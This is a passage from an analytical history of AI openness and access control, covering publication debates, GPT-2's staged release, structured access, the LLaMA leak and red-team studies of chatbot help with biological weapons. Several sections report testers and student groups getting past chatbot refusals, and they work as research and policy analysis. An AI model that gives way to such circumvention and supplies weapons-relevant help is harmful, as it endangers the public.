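Bostrom argued that partial openness could let outsiders correct developers' bias about safety. Developers quickly learn whether a system works but have fewer chances to learn whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Bostrom compared this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists slightly outside the work had challenged the flu researchers doing it. Outsiders may also care more about safety for its own sake, because they profit less from a more powerful system.

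He therefore recommended sharing safety techniques and letting external researchers contribute to safety work if a developer could arrange it "without disclosing too much sensitive information". He also welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which would help governments prepare but might speed up the race.

Most of the difficulty lies in the condition about sensitive information, and Bostrom did not say how much would be too much to share. An outsider who sees too little cannot correct the developer's bias. Bostrom warned that nearly every group considers itself unusually altruistic and careful, whether or not it is, and could use that belief to justify keeping others out.

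He also considered the plan in Sutskever's email, in which a laboratory is open at first and becomes closed later. The plan's advantage is that anything published early will probably have spread anyway before the dangerous stage. But if a laboratory can stop being open whenever it likes, other people have no reason to treat its openness as a promise to share the final benefits.

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) tried to turn these distinctions into rules that companies could adopt. She separated strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, from technical information, such as papers, data and code. Papers and data seemed safer to share than code, because other researchers often struggle to reproduce a neural network from its description. She thought releasing all the code for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities,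 would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it. But she suggested publishing the code that defines the system's objective while withholding the code that pursues it. The public could then check whether the objective reflected society's values.

Krakovna admitted that outsiders would struggle to verify what a company had shared. Her proposal also suits a system whose purpose is written in its code. But developers first train a large language model to predict the next word, and publishing that objective would reveal almost nothing about what a user could learn from the finished model.

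### OpenAI and MIRI plan to publish less

OpenAI made its reservations about openness public in a charter in April 2018. It still published most of its research, but it now expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Bostrom had recommended a similar division. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter contains no test for deciding when a result is too dangerous to publish.

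The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, went further that November. MIRI worked on the theory of how to make advanced AI pursue the aims its designers intend. In *2018 update our new research directions*, the institute's director announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety (Soares, 2018).

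Soares gave two mathematical examples to explain why MIRI could not simply publish its safety work and withhold the rest. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes computers more reliable but no faster. MIRI should spread discoveries like that as widely as possible. But its discoveries might turn out to be more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though it cannot classify a photograph by itself. Soares thought that nobody could tell in advance which kind of discovery MIRI would make, and that finding out might take years.

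The old policy had also inhibited MIRI's staff. Researchers who knew they would have to publish an idea tended to avoid it until they had thought through its possible misuse. When the institute set up closed rooms and retreats, researchers reported thinking more freely. The wartime bomb project had used a "need to know" rule to limit what each member of its own staff knew, whereas MIRI wanted colleagues to talk freely with each other and to check for danger only before sharing an idea outside the institute.

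Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from scientists elsewhere, and would lose some collaborators working on the same problems. In return, it could later choose whether to share a finding with the public or only with groups that took security seriously.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences. But it was a poor experiment, because outsiders could not see what MIRI had withheld and so could not judge whether the secrecy had prevented any harm. The evidence that secrecy helped the research came from the researchers' own impressions.

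### The Malicious Use report

Clark also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a 26-author report published in February 2018 after a workshop in Oxford the year before. The report covered only technology that existed or might plausibly exist within five years. It left out races between developers and concentrated on people who use AI to attack others.

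The scenarios in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, cover digital, physical and political security. In one, criminals use AI to work out that the administrator of a security robot likes model trains, then infect her computer through an advertisement for a train sale. In another, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot that recognises a finance minister's face. Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to let unskilled people do things that used to take expertise, such as shooting at long range with a rifle that aims itself. Researchers now call this kind of effect uplift. None of the scenarios involves a model that teaches someone how to make a weapon.

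The report asks whether AI researchers should sometimes delay publishing a finding or withhold it. One of its four ideas for further study is to assess the risks of some research before publication, particularly work on computer security or on ways of fooling AI systems. Brundage and colleagues wondered whether this was premature, because few critical systems relied on AI yet and nobody knew which research mattered most for security. Waiting has drawbacks too, as the H5N1 dispute had shown.

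Another idea, "central access licensing", came from businesses that already sold services such as image recognition. Customers sent in a picture and got an answer without seeing the technical details. A developer could use the same arrangement to offer an ability widely while making misuse harder. Brundage and colleagues doubted that the arrangement would last as computing power grew and expertise spread. One of their scenarios shows another weakness, which is that an attacker can send a remote system many inputs and infer its parameters from the outputs.

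They also suggested that researchers could share some results only with chosen organisations that had good information security and followed suitable ethical norms. For example, trusted groups might exchange AI tools for attacking software to find and fix its weaknesses. In OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), Clark and two colleagues endorsed both this idea and risk assessment before publication. One of those colleagues, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic.

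The last idea was to learn from other dual-use fields. Computer security specialists often keep a flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, and Brundage and colleagues thought AI researchers might do something similar. This works when somebody can use the delay to fix the problem, as a software company can within days. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a new virus that quickly. For biology, they cited the debate over experiments that make organisms more dangerous as a model of healthy discussion about disclosure.

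Brundage and colleagues did not expect secrecy to stop a determined, well-funded adversary, who could steal the code. Other researchers also often reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues still thought a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. This is a stronger argument for restrictions than it may appear, because a novice has more to gain from AI's help than a state laboratory does and is less able to steal the code.

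They also warned companies not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked any organisation that became less open to explain its reasons in public. Outsiders will often find those reasons hard to check. A company that keeps a model on its own servers for safety can also charge for every use, so outsiders can't tell from its behaviour which motive is stronger. A full explanation might also point attackers to the most dangerous material.

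### What the early writers foresaw and what they missed

These authors anticipated much of what developers did later. Central access licensing closely resembles structured access, and sharing within a vetted group resembles the trusted access programmes for biologists. Brundage and colleagues urged AI developers to use red teaming extensively. Bostrom's argument about bias remains one of the best reasons for letting outsiders test a company's models.

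These early writers on AI risk did not foresee that a general product, sold or given to the public, would carry weapons-relevant information along with everything else it had learned. Bostrom knew that AI research was general, but his exception for autonomous weapons treats a weapon's code as a separate part that a developer can decide not to release, and a language model has no such part.

Dr. Amoral has to download the plans and own a supercomputer, and the assassin in the *Malicious Use* report has to buy a robot, but a chatbot's user only has to ask a question. Krakovna's ranking of papers, data and code by how dangerous they are to share omits the answers a finished system gives, which a company can provide to millions of people while keeping all its code secret.

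The early debate also concerned information leaving AI laboratories. Writers at the time had little reason to ask what biologists and weapons scientists should tell AI developers, or whether a laboratory's staff might need a security clearance, because AI systems then recognised images and played games, and testing them did not require a virologist. The five years that Brundage and colleagues had considered ended in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's public release.

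By April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework covered the possibility that its models would help someone create a biological weapon (Fortune, 2025). Altman still wanted to put general AI in as many hands as possible. But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledged that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and he called for society-wide defences that work against any pathogen. In 2015 he had expected many other AIs to deal with a malicious user, or "Dr. Evil". In an epidemic, those AIs would help only if people could turn their advice into vaccines, protective equipment and clean air before the disease spread.

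## From withholding papers to controlling the use of models, 2019 to early 2023

Ten months after predicting in its charter that it would publish less, OpenAI held back a model because it feared misuse. Over the next four years, developers also lent models to partners under contract, kept them on company servers, and sent copies to researchers who applied. These arrangements were not designed with weapons in mind, but they were the first real trials of ideas that had existed mostly on paper. Companies later used several of these arrangements to limit access to biological knowledge.

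### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it trained on text from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued them as a fluent news story quoting an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the company's fears, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. The company released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, along with the training code and data.

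Toby Shevlane, then a doctoral student at Oxford, interviewed OpenAI staff about the decision and reported what they said in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. A senior employee told him about generating fake stories in an airport, about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and being alarmed at how good they were. Staff also wanted to set a precedent while the stakes were low, because they thought researchers would otherwise be unprepared when a truly dangerous model arrived. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before a competitor released a similar system. Staff were watching Google, whose researchers had in January described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting possible use of such a system.

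In May OpenAI said it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each. It released the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the unreleased versions with researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers received a copy of the model, a secure connection for generating text, or both.

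*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises OpenAI's contract with its partners. Partners could use the model only for agreed purposes and could not pass it on. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models. They also warned that every extra partner made a leak more likely.

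Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Terrorism researchers at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. They could not have learned this only by questioning the original model.

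OpenAI's staff also watched websites and forums where people might plan to misuse the model. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly soon after the announcement, from people who seemed to understand little about machine learning. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak support for releasing the full model, because the public had only had the smaller ones. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that they had little chance of detecting a state or a sophisticated criminal group.

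### What the critics said

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained that a few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement while academics still could not. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse." The EFF also thought that OpenAI had listed dangers without publishing the analysis others would need to check them.

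Others doubted that withholding the model would stop the people OpenAI should worry about. Jeremy Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that an organisation could train its own copy in a month for about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. A foreign government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay this, but many of the small organisations that might study or resist the campaign could not. Howard still saw some value in a delay of a couple of months to give people time to prepare, and said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

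Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, proposed a general rule in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019): society should restrict "destructive" technologies, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, but publicise "deceptive" ones, because they lose much of their power once people know about them. Photoshop did little lasting damage because everybody learned that photographs can be faked. By Zhang's rule, OpenAI should have released GPT-2. The rule was easy to apply in 2019 because GPT-2 wrote poorly about highly technical subjects. It is unclear how the rule applies to a later model that can write both a fake news story and competent advice on virology.

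Shevlane also found that staged release is hard to justify because AI research advances in small steps. A laboratory has to identify a dangerous ability that people cannot already get elsewhere, yet most papers improve only slightly on earlier work. One researcher mocked OpenAI by quoting GPT-2's small gain on a test of predicting Wikipedia text and adding, "So it's dangerous now." Many colleagues also took any claim that a model was newly dangerous as a claim to scientific credit.

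### Waiting for everyone else

OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 only if other groups that could build a similar model also held theirs back. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of the company, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of their own model, GROVER. But two researchers at Brown University published a model like GPT-2 that August, partly to show that they could, and a team at Google's cloud computing business was eager to give free computing to people attempting the same thing.

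Shevlane called the result a partial success. He estimated that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months longer to download a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the staged release would mainly have affected people with low or moderate skills and resources. They also concluded that keeping the full model secret was no longer workable because motivated groups could reproduce it.

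OpenAI also chose who studied its model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that outside auditors might fear losing early access if they published unflattering findings, and suggested that a neutral board choose the auditors instead.

### The Partnership on AI's norms

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, began working with OpenAI in 2019 on publication rules for the whole field. Partnership staff listed alternatives to publishing everything at once. A researcher could promise to publish on a fixed date, wait until a rival was about to release similar work, or set a date to reconsider. An "ask for access" policy would let selected people examine the work first.

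They also explained why it would be hard to choose those people. A security researcher who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software can tell Microsoft, but someone who invents a way to make realistic fake videos has no obvious person to tell. Experts on detecting fakes might qualify, but anyone can claim to be one. Checking such claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping, and a public search for the right experts could reveal what the inventor wanted to keep quiet. One proposed remedy was a standing pool of advisers who had signed confidentiality agreements.

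Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published in May 2021, made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and make it normal to discuss those consequences. Managers should look for problems earlier and praise staff who find them. Conferences and journals should consider consequences during peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

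None of this established when a laboratory should withhold a model. The organisation had found no consensus in two years of meetings, and some researchers told it that consequences were not part of their job. A conference also could not stop an author from publishing, since anyone can put a paper or a model online without its approval.

### Shevlane's case for structured access

Shevlane thought the discussion about publication had concentrated too much on which information to share. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that a trained model is both information and a tool. The model is a file that people can inspect, copy and alter, but it can also write an essay or sort messages for someone who has never had the file. A developer can therefore let people use the model without giving them the file.

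Developers who release only part of the information about a technology run into trouble because the useful part is usually also the dangerous part. A government can reveal how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret, since these are separate facts. But someone who knows enough about a technology to use it well can usually also misuse it, and someone who knows too little cannot use it at all. The American biosecurity board faced this problem in 2011, when the methods it wanted to remove from the H5N1 papers were the ones that some flu researchers wanted to see.

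Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. Its developers published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could not run the chatbot without replacing that code, but those who found a substitute online had full use of it and could still get offensive replies.

A person who discloses information also cannot take it back, even if its dangers become clear only later, and anyone who receives it can pass it on. By contrast, a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can require users to log in, and can close accounts or withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

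Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use a system and for what. A developer that didn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and reject those who planned to use it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and copying stop people from getting around these limits. Without them, a user could retrain the model to do what its developer had tried to prevent, or share it with someone who had never been vetted.

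Engineers have tried to build such protection into copies that run on a user's own computer, such as by encrypting the weights or making a model fail if anyone alters it. Shevlane expected this to be difficult and strongly preferred a service on the developer's servers. He did not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access, because people who downloaded a version could do what they liked with it. Holding back the larger versions was also a crude measure, since a smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

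### GPT-3's service

His main example was GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. From June 2020, OpenAI offered it only through an online service, where approved customers sent text to the model and received its continuation. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had proposed a similar arrangement, which it called "central access licensing". OpenAI banned some uses, such as spam, and generally allowed safe ones, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It judged others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It could check what customers were sending, limit how much they sent and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

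Companies that built products on GPT-3 also needed OpenAI's approval. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably get it, but OpenAI wanted to avoid open-ended chatbots. In November 2022, OpenAI itself released an open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public. This shows that under structured access the developer can loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

Monitoring has limits too. On the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, a reader of apc's post about the proposal pointed out that people with a forbidden purpose will try to hide it. Thorough checks could also take a lot of work.

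### Who controls the controls?

Shevlane addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which make money from selling access and may not have to justify their decisions to anyone. OpenAI's reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its servers were partly commercial. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, records that OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without describing the model's size or training. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), Rebecca Crootof had hoped, like Brundage and colleagues in 2018, that making companies explain their secrecy would expose weak excuses.

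Shevlane replied that the company need not make the decision. Governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could similarly set rules for who gets which AI abilities. *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggested letting a trusted, neutral third party decide which uses to permit. An independent organisation could also host models from many developers and apply the same standards to all of them.

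He also questioned whether publishing a model distributes power. Everyone who downloads it can use it, but they get no say in how others use it, and communities lose the chance to set common rules. The people who benefit most may already be powerful. For example, an employee cannot use the company's surveillance software to monitor the boss, and if handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the people with legal authority to arrest someone.

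The handcuffs comparison is persuasive for surveillance but less so for a general assistant, which might help a small charity more than a government that already employs experts. The answer about outside rules works only if somebody makes them. In 2022 no neutral body decided who could use GPT-3, so the objection was accurate at the time, even if a better arrangement was possible.

The argument has a different weakness when applied to weapons knowledge, because users keep the answers even if they never get the model. Closing an account after the model has explained how to do something dangerous only prevents further questions, so the developer must refuse or block the answer before it reaches the user, or trust the person who receives it.

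### The toxic molecules exercise

In March 2022 the staff of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, described how their own software could propose dangerous molecules. The company used AI to find new molecules that might make good medicines, and the software normally avoided toxic ones. A Swiss government laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The staff had never thought seriously about misuse of their work. To prepare for the talk, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead.

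Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues reported the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included some known chemical warfare agents, none of which were in the training data, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

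The figure of 40,000 sounds more alarming than the evidence warrants, because the molecules were only predictions. The company did not make any of them or study how they could be made. Some might be harmless or impossible to make. The list included known agents, which suggests that the predictions had some value, but a person with the list would still need the materials, the equipment and the practical skill to use them without being killed.

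Urbina and colleagues did not publish the molecules, and the company kept control of its software, a commercial product. They were uneasy about publishing even the general result and wrote that they had crossed a grey moral boundary. In Bostrom's terms, the commentary was an idea hazard, because readers learned from it that ordinary drug-discovery software could do this, and the press spread the news far beyond chemists. Publication was easier to defend because a specialist who knew that such software predicts toxicity could easily have had the same idea. Urbina and colleagues also wanted to warn all of the hundreds of companies using similar tools, and a private warning could have reached only the ones they knew about.

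They noted that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. They favoured a form of structured access, in which developers would offer such models through a controlled online service and supply code and data on request. They also suggested a hotline for reporting suspicious work. Vetting customers would not have prevented this exercise, though, because the people who ran it worked for the company and used their own software.

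### Copies for approved researchers

Services like the one for GPT-3 let academics see a model's answers but not its weights, which frustrated those who wanted to study how the model worked. In May 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to help them by releasing OPT, a family of models built to resemble GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller versions. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for the largest, OPT-175B, and those Meta approved received the weights under a licence that barred commercial use.

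Meta did much the same on 24 February 2023 with LLaMA, which came in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and could run on a single graphics processor. OPT-175B had needed a set of expensive machines, so a stolen copy would have been useless to most people. LLaMA's efficiency made it easier to use, both for university laboratories and for anyone else who obtained a copy.

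About a week later, an anonymous user posted a link to LLaMA's weights on the message board 4chan. The files spread through BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of a central server. Meta asked websites to remove the weights but could not recall them. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said it still thought its release approach balanced responsibility and openness.

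Developers had already had a warning in 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service that year and intended to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked within 12 days.

Meta learned through vetting who wanted LLaMA and why, but a single leak by any recipient was enough to make the model available to everyone. The risk grows with the number of recipients, just as it does with the number of reckless developers. If each recipient had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.4% with four recipients, the number of GPT-2's partners, and 63% with a thousand. Careful vetting therefore cannot protect a file that a developer wants to share widely. The licence did not help much either, because it bound only the people who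 had accepted it, not those who downloaded the leaked copy.

People who had the weights could also change them. In March researchers at Stanford trained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions for less than $600, using examples generated with one of OpenAI's models, and published their method. Volunteers got LLaMA running on laptops. Much of this work was useful, and Meta seems to have found the consequences tolerable, since it let almost anyone download the next version in July. But if LLaMA had contained seriously dangerous knowledge, Meta could not have added a safeguard to the copies already in circulation.

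Sharing secrets with selected people can work in a smaller group. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who found a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin, left its genetic sequence out of their paper and gave it to researchers developing an antitoxin. Those researchers needed the sequence urgently and had an obvious reason to protect it. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could screen customers before giving them model access, as some firms that sell synthetic DNA do. An AI company that approves the wrong person for an online service can at least close the account.

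Shevlane had described ways to give researchers more access to a model than a chat window allows, without giving them a copy of it. A researcher could send the developer a program for analysing the model's internal workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Developers could also give special accounts to trusted researchers and to outside evaluators who need deeper access than ordinary customers. In early 2023 developers offered little of this for their strongest models, so a scientist who wanted to study how one worked internally usually had to ask for its weights.

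## Testing commercial models for weapons help, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the debate shifted from what scientists should publish to what a commercial product will tell any customer. Earlier users had been research partners under contract or businesses whose plans OpenAI had approved. Now anyone with an internet connection could ask a question, and could keep asking until the answer made sense. OpenAI could not read each answer in advance, as a journal editor can read a worrying paper before printing it, because the system composes a new answer to each question.

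Much of what a chatbot can say about weapons is already published. Any danger comes from how quickly it finds the relevant parts and explains them to someone without training. Companies first tried to judge the danger by having specialists question the models. Researchers later began comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet.

### Outside experts try GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, seven months before the release. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 took part, from fields including law, healthcare, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They worked with early versions of the model, one of which followed instructions but had only minimal safeguards. The experts found the raw model, which had learned to predict text but not to answer questions, hard to use,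 so OpenAI did not concentrate on it. Even a model without safeguards needs some training to be helpful before a biologist can test it properly.

Some testers put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was the model's ability to find public but obscure information and explain it to non-experts. The model could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring what a weapon would need. But many of its answers were too vague to use or contained mistakes that could ruin the work, and the long answers were the least reliable.

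This was more expert opinion than measurement. OpenAI did not publish how many questions the comparison used. The people who saved time were specialists, but the company worried mainly about people without scientific training. It also acknowledged that most of its testers were highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that they probably looked for risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

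The testers had different impressions of GPT-4. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that he had used it to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023). OpenAI's report, by contrast, records that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. White had connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and other sources, which may explain the difference. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly with a version that lacked safety features, looking for anything that made it much more dangerous than Google. She told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its detailed, procedural answers were a little new but that she "didn't think it was that scary" (Gaulkin, 2023).

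Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 would help criminals, expected the risks to grow as more people used it. Her employer, CSET, quoted her as saying that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment". She wanted a public register of incidents involving language models, like those for consumer fraud.

OpenAI published few examples of the model's answers about weapons. Sarah Shoker, who worked on that part of the testing, said the company wanted to inform well-meaning readers without informing malicious ones. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Gaulkin that he had not seen a developer describe such risks in a real system at this length before. He also warned that internal testing can create pressure to hide problems, and readers who cannot see the dangerous answers are unlikely to notice if that happens.

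### Anthropic goes to the Senate

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) covers only biology, but in more depth, and describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts began by deciding which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would have to be. One alarming answer rarely matters, because an attacker needs many correct answers in a row. If a model is right 80% of the time at each of ten independent steps, it gets all ten right about 11% of the time.

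The experts used a secure connection without the monitoring applied to public users. They still had to learn how to get past the model's own refusals, so Anthropic had removed system-level safeguards but not all the model-level ones. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level information, often in a few areas and rarely in most. Larger models did better. Anthropic thought the added danger was probably small but growing quickly, and might become real within two or three years. Automatic filters and changes to the training both made harmful answers harder to get, and the company added them to its public model.

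Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented these findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that, without added safeguards, models would fill in all of them within two to three years. He asked Congress to require safety tests before release and accepted that this might slow AI development considerably.

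Anthropic's warning deserved a hearing because it concerned the company's own product, but the senators had little evidence by which to judge it. Amodei only outlined the evidence and offered private briefings to anyone who wanted more. Anthropic also hadn't measured uplift. Its post lists a comparison between a language model and a search engine among the experiments it still hoped to run, so the claim that models provided help beyond what was on the internet depended on the experts' judgement.

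### Promises and an executive order

Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external testing of their systems for risks such as those to biosecurity and cybersecurity. President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October. According to *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the order required companies with the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government, though not to the public.

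President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This ended the companies' duty under the order to report to the government, but by then they had written testing into their own policies. Anthropic observed in 2025 that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentioned biological risk. However, a company can change its framework at any time.

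### An hour in a classroom

The first widely discussed attempt to see what untrained people could learn from chatbots was a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four people, students without a scientific background and some of their instructors, spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4 and several other publicly available models. The developers supplied no versions with the safeguards removed, but the groups met few refusals and usually got past them.

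Within an hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that experts consider threatening, found published methods and suggested how someone without laboratory skills might proceed. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists credibly identified a pandemic agent, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

The exercise had no control group that spent the hour with only a search engine, so it is impossible to tell how much the chatbots added. The three groups could also use search engines on their own devices while they worked. The students had heard experts lecture on biological risk, which probably helped them ask better questions than most beginners would. Soice and colleagues called their work a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the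 whole process. They felt able to publish partly because the viruses a non-expert might obtain were unlikely to start a pandemic even if released deliberately, and people without scientific training could not obtain the one virus that would certainly start one.

They recommended that outside specialists test large models before public release and that developers leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data. They estimated that removing less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all the risk. Removing them would first require a list of those papers, which would itself be an attention hazard.

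### RAND adds a control group

In the summer of 2023, RAND ran the missing comparison between planning an attack with a chatbot and planning one with the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios, which included a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The study used no classified information and required no security clearances, whereas the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had needed clearances even though they worked from open sources.

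Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9. They discussed their disagreements in person before settling on final scores. RAND then combined a plan's biological score *b* and operational score *o* into a "viability" of √(*b* × *o*), which is lower than the ordinary average when a plan is strong in one respect and weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability of 2.37 compared with an average of 2.88.

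The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and those with a chatbot averaged 3.30. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not usefully help plan a biological attack, and that their troubling answers mostly repeated what was already online.

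RAND's finding that chatbots gave no benefit relies on a control group of only four teams. One of them spent the first page of its attack plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and it got the lowest score of the four. Excluding that scenario would make the chatbot teams look even worse, at 3.14 against 3.70, so that team does not explain why RAND found no benefit, though it does show how much one team's attitude can shift the averages.

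RAND did not give the teams a version without safeguards either. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more, but its users had to check its facts and work around its safeguards, which slowed them down. RAND therefore measured how much two public products would have helped attackers in 2023. A team that stole a model's weights and removed its refusals might have done better.

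RAND had noticed the trouble with refusals during the exercise and added a team with long experience of language models. That team's plan scored highest, at 5.24. The team succeeded mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, and its skill at getting past safeguards made no difference. The judges also did not formally discuss its plan, and such discussion lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Two further teams, who knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last even though they had a chatbot.

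### OpenAI tests a variant without refusals

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which appeared the same month as RAND's report, tested individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered five questions from Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon.

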